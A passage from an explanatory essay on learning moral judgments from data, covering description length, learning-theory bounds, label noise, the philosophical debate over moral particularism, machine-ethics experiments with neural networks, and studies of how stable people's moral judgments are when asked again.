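| Random, evenly split | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trivial, 95 percent alike | 286 | At most 286 |
| Ordered, evenly split, with 10 percent exceptions | 1,000 | 469, plus the rule |

There are no sharp boundaries between random, trivial and ordered data, and the same labels can be random with one list of features and ordered with another. For example, if a doctor's decisions depend on missed appointments that nobody recorded, the decisions can be random given the recorded features but ordered once missed appointments are added.

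Howard and Muntean trained neural networks on dilemmas about who should be saved in a lifeboat, and some did reasonably well. The features included whether people were women, men, children or elderly, but not their race, marital status or class of passage. In his review of *Philosophy and Computing*, which includes Howard and Muntean's chapter on artificial moral cognition, Klein points out that this selection already expresses deep moral commitments. He adds that part of our moral skill is picking out what matters in an ambiguous situation, which the researchers had done before training the networks. A network's success shows that the labels are ordered once someone has chosen such features.

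### What a rule with exceptions saves

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers, half of them "A" and half "B", and a rule predicts all but 100. Recording the answers without the rule takes 1,000 bits. With the rule, we can use a two-part code, which states the rule and then the exceptions. Because exceptions are rare, the best code for them uses very few bits for the long runs of cases that follow the rule, and needs 1,000 × H(0.1), or about 469 bits, on average. Listing the 100 exceptions by number would be no shorter than recording the answers directly, since each number up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

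The number of bits needed to state the rule depends on how many rules we might have chosen. If there are eight features and each can have one of ten weights, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible rules, and identifying one takes about 27 bits. The whole description then takes 496 bits, about half as many as the answers alone.

This saving would shrink quickly if the judge broke the rule more often. With exceptions in 40 percent of cases, the exceptions would take 971 bits and the rule another 27, which saves 2 bits out of 1,000. The saving also depends on the number of answers. For 50 answers with 10 percent exceptions, the exceptions take about 23 bits and the rule 27, so the two-part code is no shorter than a list of the answers. The judge may well be following the rule, but 50 answers are too few to justify choosing it from 100 million possible rules.

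Some early experiments were smaller still. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes one in which Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on 22 cases. Jack killing Jill was labeled permissible when innocent lives were saved, but not when he made a lot of money. Most cases also appeared with the names swapped, so there were fewer than 22 distinct situations. The 22 labels contain at most 22 bits, less than it takes to state one of the eight-feature rules. Howard and Muntean report that Guarini's networks could also predict the verdicts in a separate set of test cases. That is much better evidence of learning than a good fit to the original 22, although the test cases cover only killings of a similar kind.

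Very large collections of judgments have the opposite problem, because their shortest description may include dozens of qualifications that barely improve any prediction. With a million answers, adding 1,000 bits to the rule shortens the total description as long as the addition saves more than a thousandth of a bit per answer.

### How each kind can mislead

Random labels can mislead a researcher who tests a model on the cases used to train it. Suppose someone labels five kidney comparisons by tossing a coin. Unless one row of features is a weighted sum of the others, some set of five weights will reproduce any labels the coin gives. With ten comparisons, there is still an even chance that some set of weights will reproduce the labels, and the chance doesn't fall below 1 percent until there are 20. A neural network with millions of weights may reproduce thousands of random labels without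 an error and still be right only half the time about new cases.

The standard check is the model's accuracy on held-out cases. If the survey repeated any questions, all copies of a case must go on the same side of the split, or the model can score well by memorizing answers. The held-out set must also be large enough that a high score is unlikely to come from chance. On 100 cases divided evenly between two answers, random guessing gets 60 or more right about 3 percent of the time.

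Shuffling the labels provides a further check. The researcher randomly reassigns the real labels to the cases, which destroys any connection with the features, then repeats the whole procedure and records the accuracy on held-out cases. If the accuracy with the real labels is higher than in all of 99 shuffles, the result would be hard to attribute to luck. Shuffling can also reveal mistakes in the procedure. For example, if a researcher chose the most promising features by looking at all the labels, including the held-out ones, the model would seem to predict even shuffled labels better than chance.

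Trivial data pass the first of these checks too easily. If 95 percent of the labels are "wrong", a model that always says "wrong" will be about 95 percent accurate on new cases. Reporting the accuracy of the best constant answer next to the model's makes this visible. A model with 96 percent accuracy makes only one-fifth fewer errors than the constant answer, which may still be useful but is less impressive than 96 percent sounds. Averaging the accuracy on the "wrong" cases with the accuracy on the "permissible" cases also helps, since a constant answer scores only 50 percent on that measure.

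Agreement between answers needs the same correction. Suppose a judge ignores the cases and says "wrong" at random 95 percent of the time. If this judge answers every question twice, the two answers will match in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of cases. A researcher could easily mistake that agreement for a stable moral view.

Ordered data can also mislead, because more than one rule may fit them. Suppose that in every recorded comparison, the patient with more dependents has also waited longer. A judge who cares only about dependents and one who cares only about waiting will give identical answers, so a researcher can't distinguish them using held-out cases from the same collection. The researcher needs new cases in which the patient with more dependents has waited less time. Klein makes a similar point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ trivially from ordinary ones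 but are classified very differently. He thinks these examples suggest that the networks rely on principles unlike our own, even when they classify ordinary cases correctly.

### Why learning needs an assumption

Examples alone cannot determine how to label a new case. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe an act: whether it kills someone, whether it saves lives, and whether the agent profits. These features allow eight possible cases. If a researcher has labels for six of them, the remaining two can be labeled in four ways, all consistent with the known labels. If all four are equally likely, any method of predicting the missing labels will be right half the time on average.

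The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, generalises this point. They proved it for methods that search for the best option, and Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, apply it to moral learning. They write it as

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a possible true pattern, m is the number of training cases, a₁ and a₂ are any two methods, and d is a record of the errors a method makes. The sums run over every possible f. If one method does better than another on some patterns, it must do worse on the rest.

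The theorem treats every pattern as equally likely, which is the same as treating each label as a separate coin flip. In effect, it shows only that nobody can learn from random data, and moral judgments may be far from random. But any learner, including a child learning right and wrong from examples, has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others.

Shaw and colleagues illustrate how much the assumption matters. They divided a plane into regions according to which of several centres was nearest, assigned an action to each region, and trained two models on the same sample of points. One was a general neural network, and the other was built on the assumption that the nearest of a set of prototypes determines the action. Both classified every training point correctly, but the prototype model made fewer mistakes on other points. However, the researchers had chosen a true pattern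 that fitted this model's assumption, which nobody can do with real moral judgments.

Shaw and colleagues also consider the reply that neural networks often work well without any explicit assumption. One possible explanation is that these networks implicitly favour the kinds of patterns that occur in nature. Shaw and colleagues think this is far too vague to support guarantees about moral behaviour. They seem right about guarantees, but a network can predict well without a guarantee, and tests on new cases can show whether it does.

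### How many cases are enough

If the learner does restrict itself to a definite set of rules, it is possible to calculate how many cases would be enough. Shaw and colleagues use a result from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984:

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| − ln δ)

H is the set of candidate rules, and |H| is the number of rules in it. The highest acceptable error rate on new cases is ε, and the accepted probability that the learned rule exceeds that rate is δ.

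A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a probability below 1 − ε of matching the label of a random case. Its probability of matching all m labels is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them matches every label is below |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

For eight features with ten possible weights each, |H| is 10⁸ and its natural logarithm is 18.42. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then −ln δ is 3.00, and the bound is 20 × 21.42, or 429 cases after rounding up. Each extra feature adds about 46 cases. Halving the permitted error, ε, roughly doubles the number to 857, but reducing the risk of failure, δ, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent adds only 78 cases to the original 429. ln |H| is again the length of the rule's description, in different units, so rules that take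 longer to state require more cases.

The bound covers the worst case, and Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer cases may be enough in practice. Guarini's 22 cases would guarantee only that a rule from this set is wrong less than about 97 percent of the time, which is too weak to be useful. His network could still have learned something, but only its results on new cases could show that.

All of this assumes that the true pattern is in the set of rules being searched. Otherwise, there may be no rule in the set that matches every label, however many cases are collected. Suppose a judge thinks it right to keep a promise to do something harmless or break a promise to do something harmful, and wrong to do the opposite. One feature records whether the agent kept the promise, and another records whether the promised act was harmful. A weighted sum with a cut-off can get at most three of the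 four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, it will be wrong in at least a quarter of cases, whether it is trained on 400 examples or 4 million. The researcher could solve this by adding a third feature for whether the agent kept a harmful promise, but would have to think of that feature first.

One could search a much larger set of rules to be safe, but this would require more cases. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* criticises Howard and Muntean's proposal because it becomes a demanding search problem of infinite dimensions. If the set of rules is infinite, this bound guarantees nothing, although other bounds from learning theory work for some infinite sets.

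The bound also assumes that the training cases are a random sample of the cases the learner will face later, and that their labels are correct. Shaw and colleagues suppose that the examples show "morally optimal behavior". Their illustration uses epidemics described by features such as how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the best action is the one that minimises deaths. Few moral questions have such a clear standard. Shaw and colleagues accept that an action can be proved moral only relative to a particular ethical theory, if at all, and that finding a suitable set of rules and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

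They therefore suggest two other tests. One is to see whether artificial agents that learn from each other converge on the same moral views. Each agent moves towards the others' positions, giving more weight to those it trusts, and it can stop listening to agents whose actions it judges immoral. The other is to extract logical statements from the network and check that they don't contradict each other.

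Neither test can tell ordered data from random or trivial data. Three agents that learn from coin flips and rate an act 0, 3 and 9 will all settle on 4 if they trust each other equally, even though the coin flips contained nothing to learn. An agent that permits everything is perfectly consistent. Shaw and colleagues had not built the system, and they list a working consistency checker among next steps.

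### What noise does

People sometimes give labels that do not match their own views. In the simplest model of this, a judge has a fixed rule but gives the opposite answer with the same probability η in every case, independently each time. If η is below one-half, the best possible predictor gives the answer the rule implies and matches the judge's answer with probability 1 − η, which is called the noise ceiling.

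Researchers can't see the rule, but they can estimate η by asking the same questions twice. Two answers to a question agree if both follow the rule or both depart from it, so

agreement = (1 − η)² + η²

Writing a for the agreement and solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If the two answers agree 85 percent of the time, η is about 8 percent and the ceiling is about 92 percent. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the rule, so a judge disagrees with themselves nearly twice as often as they depart from the rule. People often mistake the agreement rate for the ceiling.

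The calculation changes if some cases are harder than others. Suppose the judge always gives the same answer in 70 percent of cases and tosses a coin in the other 30. The two answers will again agree 85 percent of the time, with 70 percent from the easy cases and 15 percent from chance matches in the hard ones, but no model can be more than 85 percent accurate. An agreement of 85 percent therefore implies a ceiling between 85 and 92 percent, depending on how evenly the noise is spread across cases. If the judge remembers the first answer and repeats it, the ceiling will look higher than it is.

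Response stability measures how often a judge gives their most frequent answer. With many repetitions it estimates the ceiling directly, and the formula doesn't apply to it. The ceiling depends on what information the model has about the judge as well as the case. In the kidney comparison that divided participants almost evenly, a model given each participant's usual choice would be right about 86.4 percent of the time. Without information about who was answering, a model could reach only 52.9 percent, by always predicting the majority's choice.

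In a simulation, researchers can calculate the ceiling exactly because they create the judges. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* compares a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated participants with a predictor that knows each test participant's exact weights. Any gap in performance between the two is due to the network. Nobody knows the weights of real judges, so researchers estimate the ceiling by asking them the same questions more than once.

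Noise also makes the rule harder to find. If η is 8 percent, even the judge's true rule has almost no chance of matching 429 labels in a row, so the learner can't discard a rule for a single mismatch. It has to look for the rule with the fewest mismatches. The true rule will mismatch a share η of the labels. A rival that differs from it in a share ε of cases will mismatch a share η + ε(1 − 2η), so noise shrinks the gap between them from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Since random error in such a count falls only with the square root of the number of cases, the number of cases needed to detect the gap grows roughly as

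1 / (1 − 2η)²

The learner needs nearly three times as many cases when the noise rate η is 25 percent as when it is 8 percent, and about 18 times as many when it is 40 percent. At 50 percent, the judge's verdicts contradict the rule as often as they follow it, so the data are random even if the judge holds the rule firmly.

More cases can make up for noise only if the judge's departures from the rule are unrelated to the features. Suppose a judge believes that body weight is irrelevant to who should get a kidney, but tends to pass over obese patients when tired. These departures all go in the same direction, so a larger sample would make the learner more confident that a higher body weight counts against a patient.

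## Philosophical arguments over whether moral judgments follow a pattern

The calculations of learning theory assume that some rule links the features of a case to the judgment, but some philosophers doubt that such a rule exists. Moral generalists think that good moral judgment depends on principles, and moral particularists deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version of particularism, on which there may be some true moral principles, but they are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Bolder particularists claim that no finite list of principles could cover every truth about right and wrong.

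### Why McDowell thinks virtue has no rulebook

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. A kind person, for example, attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes one person's right is more important than the fact that someone else will be upset. Real kindness must therefore include a sense of when fairness matters more, and McDowell thinks every virtue depends on the others in this way. He concludes that virtue is a single ability to see what a situation requires.

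He agrees with Aristotle that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully people wrote down their moral views as rules, they would eventually meet a case in which applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their minds, because the rules never fully captured their view.

McDowell also rejects the idea that a virtuous person reaches a judgment by weighing reasons for and against. When courage requires someone to stay despite danger, a courageous person treats the danger as no reason to leave in that situation, rather than as a reason outweighed by a stronger one. McDowell says that the reason to stay "silences" the danger. A weighted sum such as the Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it gives danger the same weight in every case.

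McDowell argues that people can be consistent without following a rule, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to keep adding 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that this is the same as before. Nothing in the earlier numbers ruled this out. McDowell doesn't think we should worry about such pupils. He thinks our confidence in one another rests on what we share, including a sense of what is similar to what, rather than on a rule that operates mechanically in each person's head. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgment can depend on it too and still be consistent.

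This is close to the point that no learner can extend a set of examples without assuming that some patterns are more likely than others. McDowell thinks moral views can be learned. He finds it remarkable that pupils can go on to new cases without further advice after seeing a few examples and hearing some talk about why each was the thing to do. But he thinks it would be even harder to explain how they could guess a hidden formula from so little teaching. In his view, the examples can sharpen the pupils' sense of which situations are alike because the pupils already share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A computer lacks this background unless its designers or its data provide it.

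### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, who has developed an especially radical form of particularism, argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. He calls this view holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. The humour may stop counting in the remark's favour if the remark would also offend someone. It may count only if the audience would appreciate it, and it may count for more if the mood is unduly sombre. Dancy contrasts holism with the view of W. D. Ross, who thought that some features, such as being an act of gratitude, always count in favour of an act, even when a conflicting duty is more important.

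Ross's view suits a weighted sum, and Dancy's does not. But a slightly more complicated formula can handle the funny remark. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the strength of the reason to make the remark could be

reason = funny × appreciated × (1 − offensive) × (1 + sombre)

This formula gives 1 for a funny, inoffensive remark that the audience would appreciate, 2 if the mood is also too sombre, and 0 if the remark would offend or fall flat. An extra term could make humour count against a remark at a funeral.

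Generalists make the same reply without the formula, arguing that reasons may depend on context, but in a regular way that principles can describe. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they would be accidents depends on why they hold. If being good just were being a pleasure without malice, for instance, it would be no accident that pleasure counts only in some cases. Someone who only wants to predict judgments can use even an accidental regularity, as long as it lasts.

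Holism would be a serious problem for a learner if an unlimited number of conditions could change a reason. A researcher could ask about all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features. Thirty such features allow more than a billion combinations, and if the verdict on one revealed nothing about the others, no survey could be large enough. Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to something similar, because they deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. He objects that this leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. It is hard to understand what "counts in favour" of an act means if there is no expressible way to get from such considerations to a verdict.

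Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. Some critics reply that moral wisdom may be a skill that works over a wide range of situations and fails in utterly novel ones. If so, a learner would find plenty of regularity in ordinary cases, but its success there would be weak evidence of how it would judge utterly novel ones.

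### Whether moral terms have a shape

Some particularists also claim that moral terms are shapeless, meaning that the cases a term covers have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral language. They often make this claim about "thick" terms, such as "cruel" or "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. A beating, a joke and a long silence can all be cruel, and it isn't obvious what else they have in common.

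Most philosophers on both sides accept supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So one could in theory list every possible act by its full non-moral description, with one verdict for each. But the verdicts might follow no more of a pattern than a series of coin flips.

Shapelessness has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the meaning of "cruel" includes no non-moral description of what cruel acts have in common. This leaves open that someone who already knew which acts were cruel could discover what unites them, just as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common long after people had a word for it. The strong version is that nothing non-moral unites cruel acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflection on moral concepts is not enough to settle whether the strong version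 is true.

Models trained on moral judgments could therefore provide some evidence. If a model predicted people's use of "cruel" in a wide range of new cases from non-moral features alone, that would count against the strong version. It would not count against the weak version, because the model would have learned from people who already knew how to use the word. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the researcher might have chosen the wrong features or collected too few cases.

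### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against shapelessness by asking how anyone could learn moral words if it were true. One can set out their argument in six steps:

1. Non-moral information guides moral judgments. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. When we hear that it was necessary to save a life, we decide that it was right, and when we hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our original view.
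2. Acts that are alike in every non-moral respect are also alike morally.
3. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
4. They can then apply these words to new acts, and other people understand them.
5. If right acts had nothing in common in non-moral terms, no finite set of examples could show anyone how to go on.
6. Right acts must therefore share a non-moral pattern, which people pick up when they learn the word.

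The conclusion is modest because it doesn't require the pattern to be simple or anyone to be able to state it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are willing to accept that a reason for an action in one context can be a reason against it in another, because a pattern can include such changes.

Particularists can resist the fifth step by saying that right acts have something in common, but that only people with certain concerns can see it. Someone with no interest in other people's feelings might never think of grouping a hospital visit with a tactful lie. This plausibly explains why such a person misses the similarity, but not how everyone else detects it. Kind people and indifferent people see the same faces and hear the same words. If kind people reliably reach the right verdict in new cases, something in them must be turning this non-moral information into verdicts in a regular way.

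A particularist could concede this and add that the process may be as complicated as a human brain. Moral judgments would then follow a pattern, but finding it from the outside might take far more examples than anyone could collect. Children learn moral words from a manageable number of examples, but McDowell would point out that they start with human concerns. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument makes it likely that moral judgments contain a pattern, but it doesn't show that a computer could learn that pattern from 600 answers about kidneys.

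Particularists also answer that people can recognise a similarity without having a principle. For example, we recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. But generalists point out that people can also "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules they can't state. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that people don't consult a principle, since their argument requires only a pattern.

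The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a principle. Philosophers want principles to explain why acts are right, or to guide people who have to decide what to do. A neural network with millions of weights is a finite formula that might reproduce all of someone's moral judgments, but a list of the weights would neither explain those judgments nor help anyone make a decision. Particularists could therefore be right that there are no useful principles, even if moral judgments are predictable.

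Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to the way people argue about controversial cases. People compare such a case with others and ask what the relevant difference is, which would be odd if non-moral similarities had no regular connection with moral ones. McDowell's view allows for such arguments. He says a skilful description can bring someone to see a case differently, although it won't compel agreement as a proof would. He thinks people who have run out of arguments and say "But don't you see?" may still be applying a concept correctly.

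Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that everyone has learned the same pattern. Two people who learned the word "wrong" from overlapping examples may agree about theft and promises, and understand each other well, but apply the word differently to assisted death.

### Principles that tolerate exceptions

Familiar principles such as "stealing is wrong" might describe a moral pattern only loosely. *Moral Principles as Generics* (Thakral, 2023) compares them with generics, which are sentences such as "tigers are striped" that can be true despite exceptions. Generics don't specify how many exceptions there can be. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks of reproductive age do so. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1 percent of ticks are infected, but they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are.

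Thakral thinks that moral principles work in the same way. It can be right to steal bread to feed one's family, and stealing would still be wrong even if the great majority of thefts were exceptions like this. He also notes that "stealing is wrong" would be a strange answer to "how many thefts are wrong?" Adding "usually" to the principle hardly changes its meaning, which is a standard sign of a generic. He admits that this test is only suggestive and that committed Kantians may disagree. Some generics, such as "bishops move diagonally" in chess, seem to have no exceptions, so the view also allows a principle that nobody may ever torture babies.

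If Thakral is right, a list of true moral principles would predict verdicts poorly. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" doesn't imply that a particular tick is probably infected, and Thakral is similarly cautious about inferring that a particular lie is wrong because lying is wrong. A researcher also couldn't test such a principle by counting labels, since judges who excused 700 out of 1,000 thefts because the thieves were starving could all still believe that stealing is wrong.

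Other philosophers have tried to specify the exceptions more precisely. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which exclude lying to a murderer at the door and bluffing in a game where deception is part of the fun. Neither proposal lists the exceptions, so a learner would still have to find them from cases.

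### Networks trained on killings and lifeboats

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people can reason morally without principles. Marcello Guarini explored this suggestion in 2006 with the network he trained on 22 cases of killing and allowing to die, without programming it with a moral principle. He concluded that some non-trivial classification may be possible without consulting principles. But he argued that principles best explain how people reclassify cases when they revise their verdicts.

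His network is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could sort moral cases without explicit rules. It doesn't show that the cases follow no rule, since a short rule about motives and consequences might give the same verdicts. The network was also given cases with the relevant facts already picked out, and McDowell considers picking out those facts to be much of the moral skill. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble, and who sees the friend's trouble rather than the party as the fact that matters.

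Howard and Muntean are more ambitious and aim to build an autonomous moral agent. They base it on a view they call moral dispositional functionalism. Functionalists identify a state by what it does, not by what it is made of, just as a clock is a clock whether it contains springs or a quartz crystal. On this view, a machine could have moral dispositions if its states played the role that such dispositions play in people, such as responding to the relevant facts and leading to suitable behaviour. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, adopts their functionalism for machines meant to be virtuous. He thinks this is feasible only if we stop trying to reproduce the full human understanding of concepts such as courage.

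Stenseke also rejects the simple argument that no machine can compute virtue because machines follow rules and a virtuous person doesn't. Neural networks illustrate the flaw in this argument. The program that trains a network follows exact rules for changing the weights, but none of those rules needs to mention theft or courage.

Howard and Muntean propose to produce their networks by neuroevolution. A computer starts with a population of networks and scores each one on how well it classifies the training cases. It discards the worst, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. In an extension of the model, they use NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with simple networks and can add units and connections as well as change the weights, so the researcher does not have to fix the network's complexity in advance.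 This helps if nobody knows how complicated the moral pattern is, but a network that can keep growing can also memorize its training cases.

They use the example of a lifeboat, which they take from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. They assess it only briefly and offer their data and code on request. Even complete success would show only that a network can evolve to fit these verdicts. It would be weak evidence about particularism, because particularists are most concerned about facts that nobody thought to list, such as that one passenger might have caused the shipwreck or that another might have offered to give up her seat.

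Howard and Muntean say that their model illustrates moral particularism, which is surprising because the model relies on patterns in moral data, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the existence of patterns to argue against particularists. *Pattern computationalism (pattern-alism) in machine ethics* (2017), an unpublished paper in Muntean's bibliography, puts even more emphasis on patterns and less on what a machine's internal representations mean. A model that relies on patterns can illustrate particularism if particularism means only that a moral agent doesn't have to follow stated rules. It can't if particularism means that moral terms are shapeless in the strong sense. If networks that received only non-moral descriptions of the passengers could judge a wide range of new cases, there would be a non-moral pattern. Howard and Muntean have a good case for machines that learn without rules,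 but the better their machines worked, the more they would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith on patterns.

### What people judge and what is right

A model that predicted people's moral judgments perfectly would still repeat their moral mistakes. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, it would correctly predict that people would call slavery permissible. Testing the model on held-out cases could not reveal the mistake, because the labels for those cases would contain it too. Moral labels cannot be checked with an independent test, as a cancer diagnosis made from an image can.

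Developers who train models on moral judgments often try to correct the data, which requires standards that don't come from the data itself. Workers who wrote scenarios for ETHICS, a well-known dataset, first had to pass a qualification test. The developers told them to reflect what "a typical person from the United States" would think, and discarded examples on which workers tended to disagree. These may be sensible choices, but they are decisions about whose judgments count and how to handle disagreement. Developers also tend to correct only the biases they recognise. They often look for prejudice about race or gender, but rarely for prejudice against animals, which many people who label the data may share.

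John Rawls's account of reflective equilibrium is one of several philosophical theories that connect what people judge with what is right. People begin with the judgments they are most confident of, made calmly and with no personal stake in the outcome. They look for principles that fit these judgments, then revise the principles or the judgments, whichever seem less credible, until the two agree. On this approach, survey labels are only a starting point. A model trained on first answers would not learn which of them people would give up after reflection, and Guarini thought these revisions were the part of moral thinking that most needed principles. People with different starting points could also reach different equilibria, and a slave owner whose prejudices were coherent enough might never have to abandon them.

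Ideal-observer theories define right and wrong by the reactions of an idealized judge rather than those of actual people. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew all the non-moral facts, could vividly imagine everyone's experience, and was impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. This explains how a whole society can be mistaken, and it suggests giving more weight to judges who are well informed and have nothing to gain. But nobody has labels from an ideal observer. Even if judgments changed steadily as people learned more, a researcher would have to assume that the trend continued far beyond any real person's knowledge. Two observers who met Firth's conditions might also disagree, for example about how to weigh liberty against welfare.

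Response-dependence theories tie rightness most closely to people's actual judgments. They hold that an act is wrong because suitable people in suitable conditions would disapprove of it, much as a similar view of colour holds that a tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in normal light. If ordinary people in ordinary conditions were suitable, an accurate model of their judgments would also be an accurate guide to right and wrong. But slavery would then become right if everyone came to approve of it. Defenders can avoid this by tying wrongness to the responses people have now, but then any moral mistakes in those responses would count as correct. They can instead require the judges to be better informed and more impartial than most people, but the theory then has the same problem as Firth's, since the labels we can collect come from ordinary people.

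## Experiments that ask the same question again

A learner has to work with the labels that ordinary people give, and the same person may give a different label next week. Researchers measure this occasion noise by asking the same person about the same case again some days later. A survey that asks each person once can't detect it, however many people take part. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that patient A should get the kidney rather than patient B. Those 60 might firmly favour A and the other 40 firmly favour B, or all 100 might waver, each choosing A with a probability of 60 percent. A second survey would find about 60 votes for A either way. But if everyone wavers, about 48 people will have changed their answer, which researchers can detect only by matching each person's two answers.

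Participants should consider the case afresh the second time, not repeat an answer they remember. Researchers therefore hide the repeated cases among others, or change details that shouldn't matter, such as people's names or which patient appears on the left. The length of the gap is a compromise, because people may still remember their answer after an hour, but may have found good reasons to change their minds after a year. The main experiments have used gaps of one day to about a week.

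### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In two well-known examples, a bystander can push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and a surgeon can kill one patient to give organs to five others. Participants rated whether the person should act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed.

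About half of the ratings changed. Many of the changes were small, and a move from 6 to 7 wouldn't alter a label such as "wrong". But on average, 14 percent of participants crossed the midpoint, switching within a week between thinking the person should act and thinking the person should not. The share ranged from 8 percent for the transplant dilemma to 20 percent for a dilemma called Gas. These participants moved by 3.6 points on average, when the largest possible move was six. Another 11 percent moved to or from "neither".

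Few people were erratic throughout. About 46 percent never crossed the midpoint, 33 percent crossed it in one dilemma, and about 5 percent did so in three or more. Excluding that last group as unreliable would remove only about a fifth of the reversals, because most of the occasion noise came from people who were consistent on nearly every dilemma.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked whether people had changed their minds for reasons, perhaps after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with a friend. They invited everyone back for a third round after another week, and 241 people remained in the analysis. A change made for a good reason should usually last. But participants who had crossed the midpoint between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as those who had not.

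Suppose a judge says "should" with the same probability every time, independently of earlier answers. If the first two answers differ, "should, should not" and "should not, should" are equally likely, whatever that probability is, so the third answer will differ from the second half the time. If instead everyone who switched had changed their mind for good, almost nobody would switch back. The reported odds and overall rates imply that very roughly a third of those who switched did so again, which would fit a mixture of wavering and lasting changes.

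Other evidence also suggests that reasons explain only a minority of the changes. When asked directly, 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong don't treat this evidence as conclusive, because people often have poor insight into their own judgments and one of the tests was unreliable.

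### Retest correlations

Psychologists more often summarise repeated answers with a correlation. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier ratings don't help predict the later ones. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between the first two rounds averaged 0.66 over the six dilemmas. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, compared the judgments of 122 adults in two sessions and obtained the same figure. But they correlated each person's average answer over five yes-or-no dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging a person's answers partly cancels out chance variation.

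Questionnaires about general moral statements give similar results. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, its developers found retest correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, while a later study by Oliver Curry and colleagues found 0.46 to 0.75. Fairness had the lowest correlation and purity the highest in both. For instruments in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which score how people reason about moral problems, they cite correlations from 0.44 to 0.72. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires and found that responses to all three were about equally stable. The strangeness of the dilemmas therefore doesn't seem to be why people's answers to them change.

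Correlations are a poor guide to how often labels change. If everyone became one point harsher, every rating would differ and the correlation would still be 1. The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals (8 percent) but a correlation of only 0.61, while a dilemma about a baby had more reversals (12 percent) and a correlation of 0.74. This is probably because most people gave similar answers about the transplant, which left little variation for the first ratings to predict.

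Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes to 19 topics in five studies and found that the more people based an attitude on their morals, the more stable it was. This held after the studies accounted for how certain, ambivalent or knowledgeable people were, although the size of the effect seemed to vary by topic. Someone can keep the same attitude to a topic for years and still hesitate over a case where two of their values conflict.

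### Kidney decisions over two weeks

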